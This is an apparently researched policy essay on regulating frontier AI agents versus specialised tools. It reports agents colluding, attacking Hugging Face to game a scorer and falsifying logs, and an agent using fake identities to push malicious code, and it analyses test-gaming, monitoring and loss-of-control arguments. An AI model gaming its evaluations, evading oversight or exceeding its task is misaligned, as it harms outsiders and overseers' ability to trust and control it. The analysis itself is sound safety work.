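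Cyber security would probably be among the first dangerous fields to benefit from automated AI research, since an agent can run an attack and see whether it worked. Biology would probably benefit less, because better algorithms don't supply missing laboratory data. An advance in learning from very few examples would reduce the need for that data, and Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system might discover one by accident.

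AI systems that do AI research complicate the case for putting general-purpose models first. Skill at AI research is a domain-specific capability, even though the systems best at it today are general-purpose models. As with other specialised skills, a regulator who watched only general scores might miss a model tuned for it. The better reason for special attention is that AI research can also contribute to specialised dangers. The US and UK government AI institutes have warned of agents that "aid the development of AI systems specialized to cause harm".

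### Safeguards inside the company

Governments have mostly tested models shortly before release, which doesn't suit a system that does its most important work inside the company that built it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out safeguards for this internal use. The proposals came from a workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government, and the paper's authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions.

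They recommend having two safeguards ready by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even if agents do most of the work. Otherwise an agent with harmful goals might falsify a safety experiment or plant a flaw in the next model's training data.
- Developers should be able to detect agents seriously misusing computation, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised.

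Two more should be ready by the time agents can rapidly improve AI to the point of catastrophe:

- Developers should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems they use only internally.
- Developers should have enough security to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

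Some developers may already have passed the first of these thresholds, which Clymer and colleagues define as the point where giving up agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If agents really made staff four times as productive, giving up the agents would reduce output by three quarters, surely more than the layoffs would. At the 1.4-fold to twofold gains in METR's survey, output would fall by 29% to 50%, and the comparison would be close.

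The threshold for rapid improvement is much higher, and Clymer and colleagues allow that AI may never reach it. AI would reach it if agents could, within about a year and with help from only a handful of people, improve AI enough for it to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues propose no single measurement for this threshold. They say most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so waiting for a clear sign would probably mean acting too late.

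The safeguard against misused computation looks at least partly feasible. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a person, so machines do nearly all of the oversight. Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them, but a company running 30,000 agents at once will find that advice hard to follow.

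Governments know much less about this work than the companies do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that could help, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert controls. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI says governments should require companies to track their progress publicly. These measures would be useful even if feedback stays below one, because a dangerous model can remain inside a company for months at any pace of progress.

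Limits on computation help most against theft. A thief who copied a capable research agent would save years of work and might not need a team of expert researchers, but would still need chips for experiments and training. A hostile state might have enough chips, but a small criminal group probably wouldn't. Clymer and colleagues want their threshold to cover improvement with "little compute", but they define this as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. Very few thieves could get close to that much. A lower limit would make it clearer when a stolen model could become much more dangerous in the hands of someone without a large data centre.

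## Autonomous agents and the limits of safety testing

Most of the dangers described so far require someone who wants to do harm or who steals a model. Loss of control can happen without either, and it is the main reason for treating agents more strictly than any specialised tool. This argument depends on the claims that some harms come only from systems that are both broad and autonomous, and that safety tests may fail to reveal the danger in advance.

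The claim about breadth and autonomy is easier to accept, since an agent needs both freedom to act and a range of skills to resist its operators for long. A self-driving car can kill people, but it can't avoid a recall by copying itself to another company's computers. The claim about testing is more disputed.

### The argument for a ban

The best-known argument comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* whose authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan best serves a given goal over a long period. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that increase them. The argument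 has four steps:

1. An agent that maximises reward over a long period gains by securing the reward itself, which includes stopping people from withholding it.
2. An agent capable of doing that could probably also recognise a safety test, and would gain by behaving well until the test was over.
3. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that such an agent is safe.
4. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build the most capable long-term planning agents, and should control the resources needed to build them.

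Since tests can't show which agents are safe, the ban would need another way to determine which ones to cover. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating how much computation and what kind of training could produce them. Smaller systems would be exempt. Systems that only imitate people would also be exempt, because he expects even a perfect imitation to achieve little more than the person would. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless agents, and wants governments to relax it once researchers know how to build safe ones.

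### Whether an agent would secure its reward

The first step relies on several assumptions that Cohen and two other co-authors set out in an earlier paper. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must consider it possible that interfering with the source of its reward would bring more reward, and be able to test this with little downside. Some plan for taking control must also be likely to work. Cohen concludes that, if all this is true, the agent would take control and then keep using resources to reduce the chance of interruption, because that chance never reaches zero.

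An invented example shows why he singles out agents that are capable and plan far ahead. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 points a day by doing its job. It could instead spend 10 days trying to seize control of the scoring, earning nothing in that time. Afterwards it would earn 1 point a day if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

| Chance of success | Planning period | Expected points from doing the job | Expected points from seizing control |
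|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | 24 | 10 |
| 50% | 365 days | 292 | 177.5 |
| 90% | 30 days | 24 | 18 |
| 90% | 365 days | 292 | 319.5 |

Only the capable agent with the long planning period gains by seizing control. The less capable agent does its job only because it gains more that way, so its good record is weak evidence of how a stronger version would behave.

The example assumes that the agent pursues reward for its own sake, which is the weakest part of the argument. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but the resulting model need not have reward as its goal. Cohen points out that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose. He thinks reinforcement learners are much more likely to enter it, but admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference.

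A model with some other goal could still be dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour later. They also argue that self-preservation and power would help with almost any goal. That seems right for long-term goals, but a model that aimed only to finish today's task would have little use for power next year.

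The first step is therefore good reasoning about an idealised agent but a much less certain forecast about real ones. Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so current agents are probably closer to the idealised agent, though it is unclear how much closer.

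### What a passed test is worth

In the same example, an agent that only slightly suspects it is being tested would pass the test. Suppose that any attempt to seize control during a test fails and earns nothing. For the agent with a 90% chance of success and a 365-day planning period, seizing control then stops being worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is in a test.

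Developers could also benefit if an agent could never distinguish real use from a test, because it would then have a reason to behave well in both, much as drivers slow down where police use unmarked cars. Cohen expects such tricks to work only until an agent is capable enough to see through them, and says that years of successful results with weaker agents would be no evidence of how that agent would behave. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes a simpler way for an agent to pass. It could behave harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time it would already be in use, without ever having to recognise a test.

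Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous, and has a test that catches 90% of dangerous agents and never fails a safe one. If the agent passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. If half of all dangerous agents recognise the test and pass it deliberately, a pass lowers the chance only to just under 6%. If they all do, it stays at 10%. To judge how much a pass lowers the risk, the developer would need to know how often dangerous agents recognise the test, and can't learn this from the results alone.

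This is a serious problem for tests that only observe behaviour. Developers can also read an agent's written reasoning, study the model's internal activity and limit what the agent can access. The case for a ban therefore depends on those methods failing too, and on the danger outweighing the benefits the banned agents would have brought.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently, most of the evidence on agents defying their operators came from small, staged experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cyber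 security benchmark and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had received impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, which led to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier described the agents as trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

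In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards. Most of the activity came from one internal model that they describe as highly persistent, and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the participation figures may not apply to other models.

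### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by agents built on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
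|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused material that earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent.

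AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

The case modestly supports the claim that breadth matters. The agent wrote code, researched the people who ran the project and argued with them in writing. A specialised program for finding software flaws could not have done all of that, even with the same access.

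### Task persistence and long-term goals

In both incidents, agents went well beyond their tasks and kept going for days. The Hugging Face attack also resembles Cohen's prediction in one respect, because the agents tried to interfere with the process that graded them.

The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Cohen's imagined agent protects its reward indefinitely and resists anyone who might shut it down. The agents in the attack were trying to pass their current task, and some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, although the agents recruited to do this often had little budget left or little hope of passing, so they gave up less than it seems.

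Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened in the AISI tests "genie behavior". The name suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Such behavior requires persistence and poor limits but no long-term goal. AISI similarly attributes the behavior to the agent trying to complete its assigned task.

Clearer instructions, solvable tasks and firm limits should help a lot with an agent that takes its task too far, but would do much less about one with lasting goals of its own. Researchers could distinguish the two problems by repeating the tests with solvable tasks, or with no score at stake. If the misbehaviour disappeared, that would suggest the task had caused it. Misbehaviour with a common aim across unrelated tasks would be much better evidence of a lasting goal. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and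 investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how those motives arose in training, ideally with independent researchers.

The incidents are also mixed evidence about testing. Both happened during evaluations, which therefore exposed dangerous behaviour, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to make no effort to disguise their written reasoning. Cohen is concerned about agents capable enough to conceal such things, which these agents mostly did not do. Yet neither evaluation was testing for this behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. AISI noticed its own incident only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

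AISI also can't yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it treated the situation as fictional. This problem is almost the reverse of Cohen's. A developer gets useful evidence when an agent believes a test is real, but an agent that mistakes a real situation for a test could do serious damage because it treats the victims as part of the exercise.

### Tiers and strict liability

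Among those who want special rules for agents, Aguirre would base them on how many of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. His tiers run from RT-0 to RT-4:

- RT-0 systems are weak in all three and face no requirements.
- RT-1 systems are strong in one. Depending on the risk, the developer may need an approved safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before release.
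- RT-2 systems are strong in two. The developer must register before training, and release requires a safety case and independent audits.
- RT-3 systems are strong in all three. The developer needs approval before training, and must guarantee limits on harm and include an off switch that nobody can remove.
- RT-4 covers any model above 10²⁷ FLOP of training computation or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use. Governments would prohibit these until they agreed internationally to lift the cap.

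Such a system would take years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could face only ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

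Liability would give companies a reason to build less dangerous systems before any regulator had written detailed standards. It works poorly for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and there might be nobody left to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risk, which is why he also wants the tiers.

### Limits on unsupervised action

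Osogami would regulate how long an agent can act without human involvement. He thinks compute thresholds miss too much, because many agents now gain ability from computation they use after training. That computation is also hard to regulate, since agents can store results, share them or keep learning.

His rule would gradually raise the number of actions an agent may take in a row. If agents have a very good safety record with every sequence of up to 99 actions, a regulator might allow 100. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of consecutive actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could include only actions that have effects outside the agent, such as using another program. An agent that reached its limit would have to stop or consult a person.

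The rule is easy to understand, but it relies on the kind of evidence Osogami himself distrusts. An agent waiting for a particular date would have a perfect record in every shorter sequence. People who had to approve the next 100 actions many times a day would probably also stop reading them carefully.

Cooperation between agents is a further difficulty. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate without anyone planning it. Something close to this happened before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that handed its work to a new agent with more resources as its own computing budget ran low. A limit on each agent would not have stopped that project, and OpenAI had no reason to count the agents together because it thought they were isolated.

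### Scientific skill without agency

Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI, that would have broad scientific knowledge but pursue no goals. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For instance, a researcher could ask how likely a compound was to bind to a protein, but the system would not order the compound or run the experiment.

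The plan for keeping agency out of the system includes a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so the system would have nothing to gain by influencing events. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to help scientists directly, assist with research on more advanced AI, and act as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high.

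Their paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether such a system would be as useful as an agent. They argue that the system could design experiments by working out which ones would best distinguish between theories. That would cover an important part of research, but people or other machines would still have to do the work that research agents now do.

### The five test systems

The table gives an approximate idea of what each approach would permit.

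| System | Aguirre | Osogami | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | RT-1: allowed, perhaps with a safety case | Allowed, since it takes no actions by itself | Allowed as a non-agentic tool |
| Evo 2 | RT-1, or higher because of its biological uses | Allowed, for the same reason | Allowed as a non-agentic tool |
| General chat model, no tools | RT-2, or RT-3 if it is easy to make autonomous | Allowed, since a person follows each reply | Preferably replaced by a model that explains and does not imitate people |
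| Frontier research agent | RT-3, or prohibited above the compute cap | Allowed up to a proven number of actions | Replaced by Scientist AI, or allowed with a guardrail |
| General model tuned for cyber security | RT-2 or RT-3, or prohibited above the cap | Allowed with its own action list and limit | Allowed as an agent only with a guardrail |

All three approaches are designed mainly to prevent loss of control, so they place fairly light restrictions on AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2. An action limit does not stop a scientist from obtaining a dangerous design in one step. A Scientist AI could also give a malicious expert good answers about virology unless its developer restricted them. Aguirre makes an exception for this risk, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

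### Whether agency is easy to add back

A common objection to these proposals is that anyone can turn a capable non-agentic model into an agent. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

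Bengio and colleagues hope to reduce this risk by restricting the kinds of question the system answers. A company that keeps its model's weights private could enforce such restrictions and watch for customers running automated loops, but nobody could do either once the weights were public.

Aguirre's definition of autonomy covers any system that people can easily make autonomous. This makes the rule harder to evade, but it would probably move nearly every frontier chat model into RT-3, alongside the research agents. His distinction between passive and autonomous systems would then make little practical difference at the frontier. A rule that applied only to deployed agents would preserve the distinction but be easier to evade.

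Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest measuring agency from a model's internal activity. They divide agency into how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal, and their method would both estimate and adjust each of these. Regulators could then set lower limits on agency for sensitive industries, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. The method would be especially useful if agents learned to behave well under test, because it doesn't rely on their behaviour. It still needs testing, however, and anyone with a model's weights could presumably raise its agency again.

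### The value of agents

Agents are also useful because they act. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* says they could be "a substantial boon" when the benefits exceed the cost of setting them up and running them safely. A developer that gave them up would lose customers to competitors that kept them, along with much of the help its own researchers now get from AI.

Cohen can reply that his ban covers only the most capable long-term planners, and he has proposed a substitute for some of their work: an agent that talks to a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. It would have no reason to influence anything outside, because any effects there would come too late to change its reward. He concedes that such an agent couldn't interact quickly with the economy, which is where much of the commercial value lies. Osogami openly accepts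 this kind of loss and says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy.

These replies reduce the drawbacks of the proposals but don't remove them. The remaining drawbacks would depend heavily on where governments set the limit. A rule against unsupervised projects lasting months would not affect most coding assistants, while a limit of 20 actions would make many of them nearly useless.

### Ordinary security failures

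The 2026 incidents may also reflect poor security more than anything about the agents themselves. AISI's agents had open internet access, no purpose-built monitoring and some faulty instructions, and nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. A sensible security team would want to fix these problems whatever it believed about AI goals.

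This explains how the behaviour reached outsiders, but not why the agents attempted it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and had never seen its agents try to manipulate real people in this way. The setup had become dangerous largely because the models had changed.

Even so, the objection has practical merit. Tighter network controls and live monitoring would probably have kept most of the harm inside the tests, and they are far cheaper than a ban. A regulator could require them without settling what goals agents have. They would be less reliable against an agent that was better than its operators at finding security flaws. AISI says several of its cases already came close to a worse outcome, which people prevented by staying vigilant and no technical barrier would have stopped.

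## The case for regulating uses and bottlenecks instead of general models

Network controls protect outsiders whichever model is running inside the network. Some legal scholars and computer scientists would apply the same reasoning much more widely. They would leave general-purpose models mostly alone, regulate what people do with them, and strengthen safeguards at the steps an attacker has to pass. If they are right, the choice between general and specialised models matters less than it seems, because it is often better to regulate uses and bottlenecks than models.

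### Why a general model is hard to regulate

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the legal argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They compare general-purpose models with task-specific systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, and conclude that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation.

General models are hard to regulate partly because their uses share no common risk. Hiring, lending and tenant-screening software all help to make decisions about people, so they raise similar worries about fairness and one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model might write a children's story, draft a contract and debug a program, where the risks are unsuitable content, leaked client information and security flaws, respectively. A rule that covers all three can't be very specific about any of them. Regulators therefore tend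 to rely on properties that all the models have, such as size or training computation, which are easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Evaluation is also harder without a fixed task. A lender can test a loan model on past loans, because it knows which borrowers repaid. That test has an obvious goal and a limited range of inputs, and others can reproduce it. Evaluators of a general model have to test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results may change a lot once a customer adds tools or trains the model further.

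Different uses also fall under different bodies of law. Copyright lawyers ask whether an output is too close to a protected work, while officials who control weapons materials try to act before anyone has proved harm. Each field has its own experts and its own tolerance for risk, and a single AI regulator would need all of them.

Finally, responsibility is spread over many firms. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third build it into a product. Courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and the maker of a tool with many lawful uses can foresee few of the harms. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Product liability law has a rule for component suppliers, but applying it requires telling the component from the finished product, which is difficult after fine-tuning.

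Rules on a particular technique also encourage people to switch techniques. When the European Union restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law restricted.

This is a strong argument about everyday harms such as unfair lending. It is a weaker reason to regulate biological models before general ones, because the task-specific systems in the comparison are mostly decision tools, and a genome model such as Evo 2 fits that category badly. A lending model can be tested against records of past loans, but no such records exist for new pathogens, and checking a dangerous design could itself be hazardous. The specialised models that matter most here are therefore hard to evaluate too. A regulator concerned only with catastrophes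 also has far fewer harms to cover than one responsible for everything a chatbot might do.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive message can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training help against fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly handle biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and equipment and screening orders for them.

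"AI as Normal Technology" calls attempts to limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation" and argues that they are brittle. A leak of one model's weights, or a cheaper way to train a new one, could undo years of restrictions. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also mean that one flaw could affect a huge number of products, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper instead favors resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage.

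Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), sets a higher bar for government measures that act before there is evidence of harm, place the burden on toolmakers instead of attackers, or bypass normal lawmaking. The essay also acknowledges that resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record on all three. This is a serious weakness, because a plan that needs hundreds of hospitals, utilities and agencies to do their jobs well is not obviously easier to carry out than one that needs a handful of companies to obey a rule.

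*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) also calls for attention to the whole chain from a harmful idea to an actual release. Kapoor is a co-author, but unlike his two essays with Narayanan, the paper recommends attention to some models, those that developers build or tune for biology. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the studies available at the time, including one in which OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants, and found no statistically significant advantage for people using AI over people using only the internet.

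That evidence is now out of date, since later studies found large gains on computer tasks. The advice to study the whole chain holds up better, because the same gains have not clearly appeared in the laboratory. The advice to concentrate on models built for biology looks weaker now that general agents can run such models and help alter them. The categories are also merging. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched life sciences products.

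Ball objects to a different kind of rule, a licence for frontier models along the lines of US drug approval. He doubts that a single licensing body could handle every risk of a general technology, and worries that AI companies or their opponents would put political pressure on it. This objection works well against a licence that covers every risk, but less well against one limited to a few severe dangers. Instead of a licence, Ball proposes transparency about risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, specialised government testing, and private auditors who inspect the biggest developers.

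### How DNA screening works

The best-developed bottleneck control is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Researchers can order genes from companies that make DNA to specification. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describe this step as a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. The danger is older than current AI. In 2017, two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000 using DNA from a commercial laboratory, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

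A typical screening process has four steps:

1. The customer sends the company the sequence they want.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
4. If either check raises a concern, a person reviews the order and can refuse it.

The main attraction of regulating a bottleneck is that one check can cover many tools. Suppose 20 AI tools could help to design a dangerous DNA sequence. Perfect safeguards on 19 of them would still leave one available, whereas screening DNA orders would apply to sequences designed with any of the 20, and to those copied from published papers. Optional screening has a similar gap, however, because a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. According to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created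 Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, screening in the United States was still largely voluntary in June 2026.

### AI-designed sequences

Screening software has traditionally checked sequences for similarity to known threats. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 when export-controlled items are included. Similarity checks work less well when AI can design proteins with familiar functions but unfamiliar sequences.

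*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing screening software missed thousands of AI-designed variants of known dangerous proteins. The tests covered more than 75,000 variants and four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The researchers then worked with the industry to improve the software. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

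The variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work as real proteins, so the remaining 3% isn't an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who kept trying would also probably set off many alarms before succeeding. At a 97% detection rate, ten orders for such variants would trigger nearly ten alarms on average. Those alarms are most useful if companies verify their customers and share information about suspicious ones.

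The 97% figure may still be too high for future threats, because every variant in the test came from a protein already known to be dangerous. According to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, the harder problem is predicting which entirely new proteins could be a concern. One answer is function-based screening, in which software estimates what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles. To do this well, the software would need a good biological model, possibly one trained on hazardous data. Screening companies might therefore need access to models and data that their customers should not have.

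### The US screening bill

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would make screening mandatory. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Congress had not passed it by June, when SlashGear reported that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those calling for mandatory screening.

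If the bill passed, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. The main provisions are these:

- The rules would cover companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and companies that sell them machines for making it.
- These companies would have to screen for sequences on a government list and verify that customers are legitimate.
- A shared system would help companies to detect a suspicious order that somebody had split between them, while protecting customers' privacy.
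- Officials could add new sequences to the list quickly on a provisional basis.
- Auditors would check compliance, partly by trying to get past the screening at random intervals.
- Violators could owe up to $500,000 if they are individuals and $750,000 if they are companies or other organisations.

The bill would close the most obvious gap, since a buyer in the United States could no longer avoid screening by finding a seller that had chosen not to do it. It would also go further than existing federal policy by placing a legal duty on every seller. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that a 2025 executive order called for enforcement of a 2024 screening framework and for a strategy for buyers who receive no federal money.

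Two weaknesses would remain. First, Teran reports that analysts worry the bill relies too heavily on matching sequences. It funds no large replacement for the list, but it would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to research models that predict function from sequence. Second, the bill covers sales to people in the United States, so a buyer in another country could still use a foreign company that doesn't screen.

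### Restricting hazardous data

Governments could also act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the small share of biological data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, simplified here.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
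|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
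| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening before access |

Data at levels 3 and 4 would stay in trusted research environments. Approved researchers would send in their code instead of downloading the data, and only outputs that passed a safety check could leave. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights might have to stay inside as well. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records in England through a platform called OpenSAFELY. They don't use it for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

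The proposal fits what is known about biological AI fairly well, since suitable data seems to be scarcer than computation. It could also make open models safer to release. If a developer left hazardous data out of training, an outsider trying to restore the missing ability would need data that was no longer public.

But the rules would apply only to newly created data, and a great deal is already public. They also depend on models needing measurements of what viruses do in order to predict traits such as transmissibility. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If that approach generalises, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data.

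Restrictions would also slow useful research. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken months to decide on requests for human genetic data, note Bloomfield and colleagues. They propose giving researchers guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Under their proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. As with DNA screening, other countries would have to adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders even more easily than DNA.

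### When rules on the technology are still justified

Wang and colleagues don't reject every rule on AI technology. They would allow one as a last resort if it meets three conditions:

- Rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Nuclear safety is one of Wang and colleagues' examples. Radioactive contamination can last so long that governments control nuclear materials and facilities instead of waiting to punish whoever causes an accident. They accept that catastrophic misuse of AI and loss of control could also justify early intervention, but they don't assess research agents specifically. The table applies their conditions to the four arguments for controlling those agents first.

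| Argument | Are rules on uses impractical? | Is the risk severe, plausible and attributable? | Do the benefits outweigh the costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills come with general progress | Partly, in cyber security | Yes in cyber security, less clearly in biology | Disputed, because defenders want the same skills |
| Agents make biological tools more dangerous | Not shown, while basic screening remains voluntary | Severe and plausible, but tools, data and laboratories also contribute | Probably for narrow safeguards, unclear for broad limits |
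| Agents speed up AI research | Largely, because the work happens inside the developer | Plausible, with severity depending on the speed | Probably for reporting and security, unclear for limits on research |
| Agents act against their operators | Partly, because network controls help but may fail | Yes for limited harm, uncertain for catastrophe | Probably for monitoring, much harder to show for a ban |

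The evidence needed depends heavily on the rule. Modest evidence could justify a duty to report dangerous incidents, since the burden is small, while a ban on the most capable agents would need much more. The case for going straight to broad limits on general models is weakest in biology, because governments haven't yet fully tried the alternatives there.

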